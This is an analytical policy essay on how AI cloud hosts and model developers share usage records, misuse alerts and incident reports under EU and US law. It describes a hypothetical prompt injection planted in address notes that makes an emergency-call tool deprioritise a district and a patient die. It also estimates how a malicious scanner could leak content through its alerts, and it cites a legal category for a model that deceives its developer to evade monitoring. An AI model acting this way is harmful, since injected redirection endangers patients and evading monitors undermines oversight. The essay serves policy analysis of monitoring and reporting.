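Suppose EFS raises 200 alerts in a month. Customers confirm 30, call 150 false alarms and don't answer about the other 20. If every answer is right, between 15% and 25% of the alerts were real, depending on how many of the unanswered 20 were. If customers were wrong or dishonest about one in ten of the supposed false alarms, the figure could be as high as 32.5%. Anthropic can't narrow the range without seeing transcripts. It also learns nothing about the attacks that the scanner missed, because they produce no alerts for customers to review.

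Customers have to staff the review queue. Help Net Security told security teams in September that the alerts are now theirs to deal with. A large bank already has cleared staff who can do this, and they will know whether a strange request came from a real project. A firm of 40 people may have one engineer who looks at the cases on Fridays. Since an attack can be over in three hours, a Safety Case left until Friday can help document the attack but will be read too late to stop it.

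Both developers can measure their scanners' error rates on other customers' traffic. Anthropic could run its scanner on traffic from customers under standard retention, have its reviewers read what gets flagged, and assume that the error rate is similar for everyone else. That assumption is doubtful for the customers most likely to choose EFS, such as banks, law firms and drug companies, because their ordinary work involves writing about fraud, crime and toxic compounds. Anthropic has also promised not to train its classifiers on these customers' data, so a mistake that the scanner makes only on legal documents could persist until a law firm reports it in enough detail for Anthropic to fix it.

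OpenAI handles false alarms through appeals, which may clear an innocent customer but are less useful for helping OpenAI understand its own system. Customers are likely to appeal suspensions and ignore low-severity signals that have no consequences, so appeals would overrepresent the most damaging errors.

A developer could get better figures by asking customers to resolve a random sample of alerts, including minor ones, and answer fixed questions about each: whether an employee made the request, whether the work was authorised, and whether the alert's category was right. Customers can answer these questions without quoting their files.

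### Checking the scanner

Customers worry that the scanner will reveal too much, but it may also find too little, which should worry everyone else. Anthropic's September announcement addressed the customers' concern with keys, access rules and audit logs, and didn't mention attestation. These controls are worth having. An audit log in the customer's cloud account will show when the scanner opened the records, and a customer who distrusts the scanner can revoke its key. But the log won't show what the scanner did with the records or whether it worked. Anthropic's own classifiers were switched off for some of its vendors for almost a year before anyone noticed.

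A narrow signal gives some protection against leaks of customer content. If OpenAI's signal can take ten categories and four levels of severity, there are 40 possible messages, and each carries at most about 5.3 bits of information ($\log_2 40$). Even a malicious scanner that encoded content in its alerts would need 1,000 of them to leak about 660 characters, or roughly a hundred words, though it could send somewhat more by varying the timing. Customers could check this limit if they saw a copy of every outgoing signal. Abdullahi's term for what Anthropic receives, "monitoring metadata", is too vague to allow the same calculation.

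Attestation would go further by proving which program was running. But it identifies the program by a hash, which is only useful to a customer if someone trustworthy has read the code, and the developer can't publish its detection rules without helping attackers avoid them. An outside auditor could read the code in confidence and publish the hash of the version it approved. An audit takes weeks, though, and a developer may need to change its rules the same day it discovers a new attack.

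One solution is to split the scanner into two parts. An outer program would let only a category, a severity and a coded account number leave the protected area. It would rarely change, so an auditor could approve it once and customers could check its hash every time. The developer could update the detection rules inside it daily, since even a badly written rule couldn't send out a conversation.

That would satisfy a customer who fears leaks, but a regulator, or a hospital under attack, would still need a test with simulated attacks to know whether the rules inside were any good. Publishing the score would reveal very little about the rules. Differentially private statistics need a similar check, because their privacy guarantee holds only if the host added the noise.

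## Laws that limit the disclosure of usage records

A host needs a lawful way to send a developer anything, even a two-word alert. No single statute governs AI usage records, so a host has to apply data protection law in Europe, a 1986 communications law in the United States, and separate confidentiality rules that protect patients, lawyers' clients and bank customers. The same law can also treat content, metadata and safety signals differently.

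### Controllers, processors and reasons for monitoring

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. In the claims assistant example, the insurer is the controller, and the software firm and AWS are processors. A processor needs the controller's authorisation to bring in another processor. If a processor uses the data for its own purposes, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use.

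A host could therefore pass content to a developer in two ways. The developer could become another processor, acting only on the insurer's instructions, which is how InfoQ described Anthropic's role on Bedrock in June 2026. Or the developer could be a controller in its own right, with its own legal justification. Safety monitoring fits awkwardly into a processor's role, because the developer decides what counts as misuse and can cut off a customer who disagrees. A contract can still call the developer a processor, but European regulators look at who actually makes the decisions.

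The GDPR gives controllers six possible legal bases, and three could plausibly cover safety monitoring:

- Consent is hard to get. Employees can't easily refuse their employer, and the people named in a claim file may not know that anyone has shown it to a model.
- Legal obligation works only where EU or national law imposes a duty on the controller.
- Legitimate interests requires a genuine interest, a real need for the data, and a check that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples, so a developer looking for stolen keys has a good case.

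The developer must also respect purpose limitation, which stops a company from reusing data in ways incompatible with the reason for collecting it. Data minimisation limits the developer to the data it needs, and a related rule limits how long it can keep that data. Anthropic's and OpenAI's new monitoring systems make it harder for any developer to justify receiving whole conversations, because a regulator can ask why an alert wouldn't be enough. The regulator can also ask why the developer needs 30 days of records rather than seven.

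### A European hospital on a US cloud

Suppose a hospital in Vienna uses Claude to summarise patients' notes, and a US cloud company runs the model in Frankfurt. The hospital sends every request through one account and attaches the hashed email address of the doctor making it. Anthropic, in San Francisco, wants to know about misuse.

The content of a hospital's usage records is the hardest part to disclose. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of a few exceptions applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. The exception for medical care covers the hospital and the processors that help it, but is hard to apply to a developer looking for hackers. Relying on explicit consent would mean asking every patient. Removing names may not be enough, since a rare diagnosis and an admission date can identify someone. If Anthropic wanted the patient notes for its own purposes, it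 would probably need a specific law allowing it to have them.

Much of the metadata is easy to send under the GDPR, which doesn't protect organisations. The number of requests, their times and the model version describe the hospital's account. The hashed addresses are harder to send because each one corresponds to a doctor.

The EU's highest court considered coded data of this kind in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency sent comments from shareholders and creditors to the accounting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The court said that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient that can't identify the people behind the codes. But the agency still had to tell people who would receive their comments, because that duty depends on what the original controller knows. The hospital would likewise have to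 tell its doctors that Anthropic would receive their data, even if Anthropic couldn't identify them.

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published draft guidelines that apply this ruling. The EDPB (2026) would let a company assess whether data is anonymous for each recipient separately, based on what that recipient could do to identify people. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that processors are an exception, because the controller's perspective governs when a processor handles the data. The Austrian law firm E+H gives the example of an analytics company working on a retailer's instructions, for which coded customer data stays personal. A hospital's coded data, by contrast, may be anonymous for an independent research institute.

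If Anthropic acts as the hospital's processor, it can rely on the hospital's legal basis, but the doctors' codes count as personal data when Anthropic holds them. If it acts independently, it needs its own legal basis for any personal data, but the codes might be anonymous.

The hashes probably aren't anonymous in this case. If the hospital publishes its staff's email addresses, Anthropic could match them to the hashes. Anthropic could promise in a contract not to try, but Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the draft gives a contractual ban less weight than a legal one. Random codes would be much safer if the hospital kept the key.

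A safety signal such as "cyber, high" for the hospital's account doesn't identify any patient or doctor, so the cloud company could probably send it. If the signal includes a doctor's code, it becomes an accusation against one person, and the GDPR's special limits on data about criminal offences might apply.

Producing the signal also raises a legal problem, because a classifier must first read the patients' notes. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* points out that anonymising personal data for a new purpose needs its own legal basis and, for health data, one of the special exceptions as well. Producing an alert could therefore be unlawful even if receiving it is lawful. The hospital can reduce this risk by ordering the scan itself as a security measure, since the GDPR already requires it to protect patients' data. That justification is good for detecting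 stolen keys but weaker for detecting misuse by the hospital itself.

| Record | Is it personal data for Anthropic? | What sending it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' notes | Yes, about their health | A legal basis, an exception for health data and a lawful transfer to the US |
| Request counts and times for the whole account | Probably not | Permission under the hospital's contract |
| Hashed addresses of doctors | Yes, if Anthropic could match them | A legal basis, notice to the doctors and a lawful transfer |
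| "Cyber, high" for the whole account | Probably not | A lawful reason for the scan that produced it |

The GDPR also restricts sending personal data out of the EU. Regulators treat viewing data from abroad as a transfer, so the rules apply even when a reviewer in San Francisco reads notes stored in Frankfurt. Transfers to the US usually rely on either the 2023 EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which covers US companies that certify their compliance, or standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. The Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors, partly because of US government surveillance, so cautious hospitals often prefer that records never leave the EU.

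These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, the EU member states agreed a negotiating position on reforms (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It would keep the definition of personal data and add an article reflecting the ruling on coded data (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). The privacy group noyb reads the text as removing many user IDs and IP addresses from the GDPR. It also objects to a proposed article that would presume a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*). Such a presumption could help a developer justify monitoring, though health data would still need an exception. The European Parliament had yet to adopt a position, so the existing rules apply for now.

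### What the Stored Communications Act lets a host volunteer

The main US law, the Stored Communications Act, covers companies that carry electronic communications, or store or process data, for the public. It generally bars them from knowingly giving stored content to anyone else (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, 2018).

The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of metadata much less than the disclosure of communications' contents. A provider needs an exception to give customer records to a government, but it can give them to "any person other than a governmental entity". The Act therefore lets Amazon tell Anthropic which accounts use Claude, when and how much. Only other laws and Amazon's promises to its customers limit this disclosure.

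Consent is one of the three exceptions for content that matter most here. A provider can disclose content if the sender or recipient consents, and a storage or processing company can rely on its customer's consent. If AWS counts as a processing company, the software firm's agreement could cover the claims handler's prompts even if the handler never saw the terms. AWS obtained this kind of consent through its June clause on sending Fable content to Anthropic.

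A provider can also disclose content when this is "necessarily incident" to running its service or to protecting its own rights or property. If someone uses stolen keys to run up bills on a host's servers, the host could plausibly show the developer the relevant prompts and ask for help. Sending every customer's prompts, or prompts that threaten only a stranger, would be harder to justify.

In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, a provider can disclose content to a government without a warrant. This exception doesn't cover disclosure to a private company. A host that sees someone using a model to attack a hospital's ventilators could send the transcript to the FBI, but it would need another exception to send it to the model's developer, even though the developer's engineers might understand the attack better.

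It is unclear whether a safety signal counts as content. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* quotes the definition of content, which includes information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. An alert reading "cyber, high" arguably gives the purport of a prompt. If a court agreed, a host would need consent or another exception to send the alert. OpenAI calls its classifier outputs metadata, but a court wouldn't have to accept that label. The simplest solution is for the host to get consent to alerts in its contract.

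### Whether the Act covers AI services at all

Congress wrote the Act in 1986, and its definitions don't mention anything like a language model. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Act covers these models anyway. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications, and they have counted search queries, which are very similar to prompts, as content. A 2025 federal warrant application for a ChatGPT user's data also cited the Act, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have reused a standard form.

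The lawyers on the conference panel that Perkins Coie describes agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but accepted that a court could decide otherwise because its definitions are old. Those definitions are even harder to apply to a chain of companies. The software firm is AWS's customer, but it is also a provider if it offers its assistant to the public, and might need its own users' consent before passing on their stored conversations.

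A California case adds to the uncertainty. A man accused of murdering his brother tried to get the brother's messages from Snap and Meta. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled that the Act didn't protect the messages, because the companies could access users' content for their own business purposes. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) warns that under this reasoning an email company's users would lose the Act's protection if the company scanned their messages for malware.

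The same reasoning could apply to a host that keeps 30 days of prompts to look for misuse. The Act would then no longer stop the host from giving the prompts to a developer, but it also wouldn't stop the host from selling them, and people suing the customer could demand the prompts. Pell and Salgado object that security scanning is part of the service and that no other court had ruled this way. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case in September 2024 and had all the briefs by January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. A host would be unwise to rely on the ruling while that review is pending.

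### Patients, clients and bank customers

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers and most hospitals and doctors. A company that handles patient data for them must sign a business associate agreement, which limits what it can do with the data, and must get its own subcontractors to agree to the same restrictions. If a US hospital reaches Claude through a software firm that uses Bedrock, the hospital needs an agreement with the firm, and the firm needs one with AWS. AWS would need one with Anthropic before sending it patient data for monitoring. None of them can lawfully pass on the data without the required agreement.

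Under the US health department's HIPAA guidance, a cloud company that stores encrypted patient data needs an agreement even if it doesn't have the key. Even with an agreement, HIPAA usually limits the data a developer can receive to the minimum necessary. A count of alarms with no patient details would normally fall outside the law.

Legal privilege keeps confidential conversations between a lawyer and client out of court, but showing them to an outsider can end that protection. Law firms already use cloud storage without losing privilege, because the cloud company works for them in confidence. A developer that reads a firm's memo to enforce its own rules is less clearly working for the firm, and courts could reasonably disagree about whether privilege survives. Lawyers also owe their clients a wider duty of confidentiality, so a firm can't assume that a client agrees to data sharing just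 because the firm accepted the setting.

US financial privacy law lets banks share customers' details with service providers or to prevent fraud, but restricts how recipients can reuse them. Suspicious activity reports need stricter treatment because a bank may not even reveal that one exists. If a compliance officer drafts one with Claude, any unauthorised person who reads the prompt would learn of the report. A developer's reviewer might have a good reason to open the prompt, for example if a classifier flagged it after mistaking a description of money laundering for a request for help with it.

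### Courts and governments can reach what a company keeps

A developer that obtains usage records becomes another company that a court or government can order to produce them. In September 2025, US agents investigating child exploitation knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the agents used that prompt in a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account and disclose its session history.

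Pfefferkorn points out that a company that can identify an account from a prompt could probably also list every account that entered a similar prompt. Safety teams need much the same ability to find variations of a jailbreak. A developer that builds a tool for this should expect police to ask for its results.

The US Constitution gives some protection against police access to records held by companies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location records through a geofence warrant, even though a company holds the records (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). The legal directory Best Lawyers cautions that this ruling concerned location and doesn't by itself protect chat logs. It considers a 2010 appeals court decision that required a warrant for stored emails a better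 precedent.

Private parties can also obtain records through lawsuits. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve a vast number of user logs. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order requiring it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. According to Common Dreams, the judge reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones are tapped, because they had voluntarily given their words to a company that kept them. A court order can therefore override a company's promise to delete content after 30 days, if the order arrives before the content is deleted.

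*Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) describes how a secrecy order can stop a cloud company from telling a customer that the government has demanded the customer's data. A law firm, for example, then can't object that its files are privileged. Kris proposes letting customers appoint an independent proxy to defend their rights. When only the customer holds readable copies, the government usually has to approach the customer, who can object.

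The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid US order, even if they store it abroad. InfoQ reports that Chris Farris, the security researcher who criticised Fable 5's launch on Bedrock, worried that sharing data with Anthropic would expose European customers to such orders. But Amazon is a US company, so these orders could already cover the Vienna hospital's records retained in Frankfurt. Sending the records to Anthropic would add a second company that could receive an order, and the hospital might not find out from either company. The GDPR restricts compliance with foreign orders, so a provider can face conflicting demands, a problem that Congress acknowledged when it passed the Act.

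The surest way to protect usage records from disclosure is not to keep them. Pfefferkorn recalls that warrants for the location records of everyone near a crime grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored the records so that it could no longer comply. An AI host could similarly make itself unable to hand over users' prompts, but its safety team would then lose access to them too.

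### Competition law

Amazon distributes Anthropic's models and competes with Anthropic by selling its own Nova models. US antitrust law and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restrict agreements that reduce competition, which can include rivals exchanging customer names, volumes, prices or plans. A distributor and a supplier need to share some information to do business, so authorities consider its detail, purpose and effect. A monthly list of customers on Amazon's Bedrock platform, with their token counts, would show Anthropic's sales team whom to approach and could lead both companies to compete less for each other's customers. An alert that identifies an account only by a code has little commercial value, especially if only a safety team can see it.

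US authorities have long accepted that companies share information about cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law let companies share technical signs of an attack even where other laws would prohibit it, but Congress let the law lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for limited periods. A host should therefore check that the law is in force before relying on it.

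Competing developers take a greater legal risk if they agree on how to treat a customer than if they exchange evidence and decide separately. If five developers agree to refuse service to anyone whom one of them suspects, a court might consider the agreement an illegal boycott.

### Child sexual abuse material

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it. The center passes the reports to police, and the provider must preserve the reported material for a year. This is the clearest case in which the law overrides zero data retention (ZDR), because a customer's contract can't release the provider from the duty. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for these reports, so the provider doesn't need the customer's consent.

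The law doesn't require providers to search for child sexual abuse material, but AWS and OpenAI both do. On Bedrock, AWS checks images that customers send or generate. It may block a request and keep the flagged image, but only to determine whether it shows abuse. OpenAI manually reviews the flagged images it keeps despite a customer's zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement.

None of this gives the developer access when another company hosts the model. If a host sent the developer an image for a second opinion, the host could be committing the crime of distributing it. The host could still tell the developer that the model had produced such an image and describe in general terms how the user got past the safeguards. The developer would need that information to fix the model.

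The duty applies to the same two types of provider as the Stored Communications Act, so it is also relevant to whether the Act covers AI. OpenAI says the law requires it and other makers of frontier models to report this material. A company that accepts that duty would find it awkward to argue that the Act's privacy rules don't apply to it.

### Legal bans and company choices

Amazon's policy changes in 2026 help distinguish legal limits on sharing from a host's own preferences. The Stored Communications Act allowed AWS to share content with Anthropic, with customers' consent, both before and after AWS dropped its sharing clause. For an ordinary US business, Amazon's refusal to share content is therefore a commercial choice.

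| Disclosure by a US host to a developer | Position in law | Whose choice remains |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary US business's content, with its consent | Generally lawful | The host's and the customer's |
| The same content without consent | Generally unlawful, with narrow exceptions | Nobody's, outside the exceptions |
| Metadata about that business | Allowed by the Stored Communications Act | The host's, within its contracts |
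| A safety signal about that business | Probably lawful, and safer with consent | The host's, within its contracts |
| US patients' notes without the required agreements | Unlawful | Nobody's, until the companies sign them |

A cloud host can have a sensible legal reason to withhold more data than the law requires. It often can't tell whether content is legally protected, as a patient's notes may be, without reading it, so refusing to share any customer's content is cheaper and safer than working out which laws apply to each customer. This reasoning doesn't apply to a monthly count of requests screened and flagged across all of Amazon Bedrock, which would identify no customer and contain no prompts. If Amazon doesn't send Anthropic that count, privacy law is unlikely to be the reason.

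## Laws that require monitoring, reporting or the passing on of information

Privacy law lets a host send a developer a lot of information, especially metadata and alerts, but the host can still choose to send nothing. A law could remove that choice by giving the developer a right to the host's records, but none of the main AI laws passed so far by the EU, California and New York does this. They require developers to watch for serious harm and report it, using whatever records they can get.

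Some of these laws require one company to warn another. But the warning usually goes to the company that built the application, and the company that trained the model may never hear about it.

### Who must tell whom about a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems separately from the general-purpose models inside them. A system is high-risk if it does certain sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting emergency calls, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The claims assistant probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not claims for damage.

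Suppose a software firm builds a tool on Claude that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and sells it to a private ambulance company. Under the Act, the software firm is the tool's provider and the ambulance company is its deployer. Anthropic has only supplied the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that gives someone else's general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider. The software firm therefore receives the reports the Act requires about the tool.

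The ambulance company, as the deployer, has the clearest duty to report. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. Six months of logs would help an investigator much more than 30 days of them, but the article doesn't entitle the software firm to read them, let alone Anthropic.

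Distributors have a similar duty under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 24*. A company that has sold a high-risk system and has reason to think it breaks the Act's requirements must correct the problem or make sure someone else does. If the system also presents a risk, the distributor must immediately inform the authorities and the provider or importer. This comes close to making cloud companies report to developers, but it covers only sellers of high-risk AI systems, and a cloud company that sells access to a bare model probably isn't one. A distributor also acts on "the information in its possession", so it doesn't have to search for problems.

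Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The software firm could use this to get logs from Amazon or test results from Anthropic, but Anthropic couldn't use it to get anything from the software firm, because the duty to provide these things falls on suppliers. Developers of open-weight models have to sign such agreements too, since the exemption for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models.

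A provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs for as long as people use it. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, this data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. A deployer that withholds data does not breach this article, though the provider can make data sharing a condition of sale.

The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general limit of 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, and a host's awareness does not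 start it. On the most natural reading, a customer that is slow to tell the provider about an incident can leave it with fewer days to report, so the provider has a good reason to require prompt reports in its contracts.

### When the high-risk rules start to apply

The duties on deployers and distributors don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

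Sources give different dates for when incident reporting begins. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates. They differ because the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk but not the chapter on incident reports. The later dates are probably right in practice, because a provider can't have a high-risk system to report on until the classification applies.

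Many systems will remain outside the rules for longer, because the Act will generally cover a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus also strengthened the Act by allowing fines for breaches of Article 25's rules on supply agreements.

Another part of the Omnibus applies earlier, from 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the ban without intending its system to produce such material, if that result is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard and suggests that providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface,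 could track and report misuse. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, so a provider that sees less of how people use its system may also have to do less.

### What the EU requires of model developers

Under separate rules, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* shows, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The duty covers Anthropic's models wherever they run, including on Bedrock, but Amazon has no matching duty to tell Anthropic what happens there.

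Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories commit to monitoring their models after release as part of analysing risk. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, watching public forums and known malware, and analysing use in ways that protect privacy. A developer can do most of these without records from a host.

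The Code requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and application builders a clear way to report problems. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises what a report must contain, including the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

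A developer would struggle to establish the root cause of an incident without seeing the prompts. If a newspaper reports that criminals used Claude on Bedrock to shut down a power station, Anthropic will have two days to send its first report, but Amazon will hold the transcripts. Anthropic could say what it doesn't know and ask Amazon for help. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that cooperation with licensees and application builders may involve agreements to share information, but it doesn't guarantee that such requests will be answered.

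Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also signed the Code, but as developers of their own models. Amazon has therefore committed to tracking incidents that involve Nova, but not those that involve Claude.

The duty still gives Anthropic some bargaining power with hosts. It can tell a host that it needs certain records to comply with EU law, and it has a somewhat better legal basis for receiving personal data than a developer acting only in its own interest. But "keep track of" is vague, and a host could reply that a monthly count of incidents is enough.

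### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

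The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

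Ordinary misuse rarely fits any of these. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The operation against roughly fifty organisations probably wouldn't have qualified, because people directed the campaigns and Anthropic's account describes stolen data rather than mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

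New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, while California can fine one up to $1 million for each violation.

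The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered more misuse than the final law. It counted unauthorised use of a frontier model as an incident if the use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Developers would have needed good usage records to notice such cases. They need those records less under the final law, because newspapers will report most disasters that kill 50 people.

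If a host knows about an incident and the developer doesn't, neither state requires anyone to report it. The developer's time to report starts when it discovers or determines that an incident has occurred, and the host has no duty to report incidents involving another company's model. Even if Amazon counts as a frontier developer because of its own models, its duty covers only those models.

Amazon reviews its own customers' content under its own terms, so a court would probably treat the two companies as independent and not treat Anthropic as knowing about the incident just because Amazon discovered it. A state could still argue that Amazon discovered it on Anthropic's behalf, because AWS says that Anthropic requires it to review Fable traffic, and the law sometimes treats what an agent knows as known to the company it works for. California lets members of the public report incidents, so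 Amazon could tell the state voluntarily, and the state wouldn't have to tell Anthropic.

### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose that in March 2028 the laws and Amazon's practices haven't changed, and the software firm has just launched its tool for ranking emergency calls, which runs on a Fable model through Bedrock. On 1 March someone hides an instruction in the address notes the tool reads, and the tool ranks calls from one district of Vienna as non-urgent. A patient there dies after waiting two hours for an ambulance.

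On 3 March a classifier flags the hidden instruction, and an Amazon reviewer reads it. The reviewer can see that someone has tampered with the tool but doesn't know that a patient has died. On 13 March the ambulance company connects the tampering to the death.

The company must tell the software firm by 14 March if the draft guidance stands. The firm must report the death to the Austrian authorities by 23 March. Amazon didn't sell the tool, so it isn't its distributor. Amazon has to warn the firm only if their written agreement requires it. If it had warned the firm on 3 March, the firm could have fixed the tool ten days earlier, and other patients in the district would have been safer.

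The Austrian authorities must notify the European Commission, but nobody has to tell Anthropic, so the Commission may know that a Claude-based tool was involved in a death before Anthropic does. If Anthropic first reads about the case in April, Amazon will normally have deleted the content from 1 March.

| Rules | Does this death count? | Who reports, and when | Effect of Amazon's discovery on 3 March |
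|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes | The software firm, by 23 March | None, unless a contract requires a warning |
| EU, general-purpose models | Probably | Anthropic, within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, under the Code | None until somebody tells Anthropic |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | Anthropic, within 15 days of discovery, if it counted | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | Anthropic, within 72 hours, if it counted | None |

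The answers for the two states depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which SB 53 doesn't define. The phrase more naturally describes a model that nobody controls, though someone could argue that Anthropic lost control of the model when a stranger's instruction redirected it.

### How the EU handles complaints about medical devices

Medicine has had the same problem for decades. A company that makes insulin pumps sells them through distributors and may never meet the patients. The EU's Medical Device Regulation deals with this as follows:

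1. A nurse tells the distributor that a pump gave a patient the wrong dose.
2. The distributor immediately forwards the complaint to the manufacturer. It also tells the importer and the manufacturer's EU representative, if there are any.
3. The distributor records the complaint in a register, keeps the manufacturer informed and gives it any information it asks for.
4. The manufacturer reports a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. It has 10 days if the patient died or unexpectedly became much sicker, and two if there is a serious threat to public health.
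5. The manufacturer investigates. If it has to correct or recall the pumps, its distributors help to trace them.

The AI Act uses the same time limits of 15, 10 and two days, but its rules for distributors contain nothing like the third step. A pump manufacturer is legally entitled to information about a complaint from its distributor, whereas only a contract could oblige Amazon to give Anthropic such information.

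US rules depend more on hospitals than on distributors. A hospital must report a death linked to a device to both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 10 working days. The manufacturer must include in its report whatever it can find out by contacting the hospital, so it can't simply report that it had no information.

### How well medical reporting works

Medical reporting systems have a mixed record. In 1986 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that hospitals reported less than 1% of their device problems to the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach the agency. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990. For medicines, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of harmful side effects went unreported.

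Manufacturers can be slow to report problems even when they know about them. Everhart and colleagues (BMJ, 2025) examined more than four million medical device reports that the FDA received between 2019 and 2022. About 71% arrived within the required 30 days, and about 9% arrived after more than six months. Many of the rest had missing or invalid dates.

Reports can still be useful when most problems go unreported, because a safety team may need only a few similar complaints to find a faulty part. Stein and colleagues describe incident reporting in healthcare as at least partly effective, and conclude that it works best when reports lead to standard corrective actions. They also warn that monitoring paid for by industry can be poor. Monitoring paid for by AI companies would be prone to the same problem.

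AI supply chains can also be longer than the one between a pump's distributor and its manufacturer. Suppose victims complain to an application builder in 80% of cases, the builder forwards 80% of those complaints to the host, and the host forwards 80% of what it receives to the developer. Only 51% of cases will reach the developer (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Where the medical comparison fails

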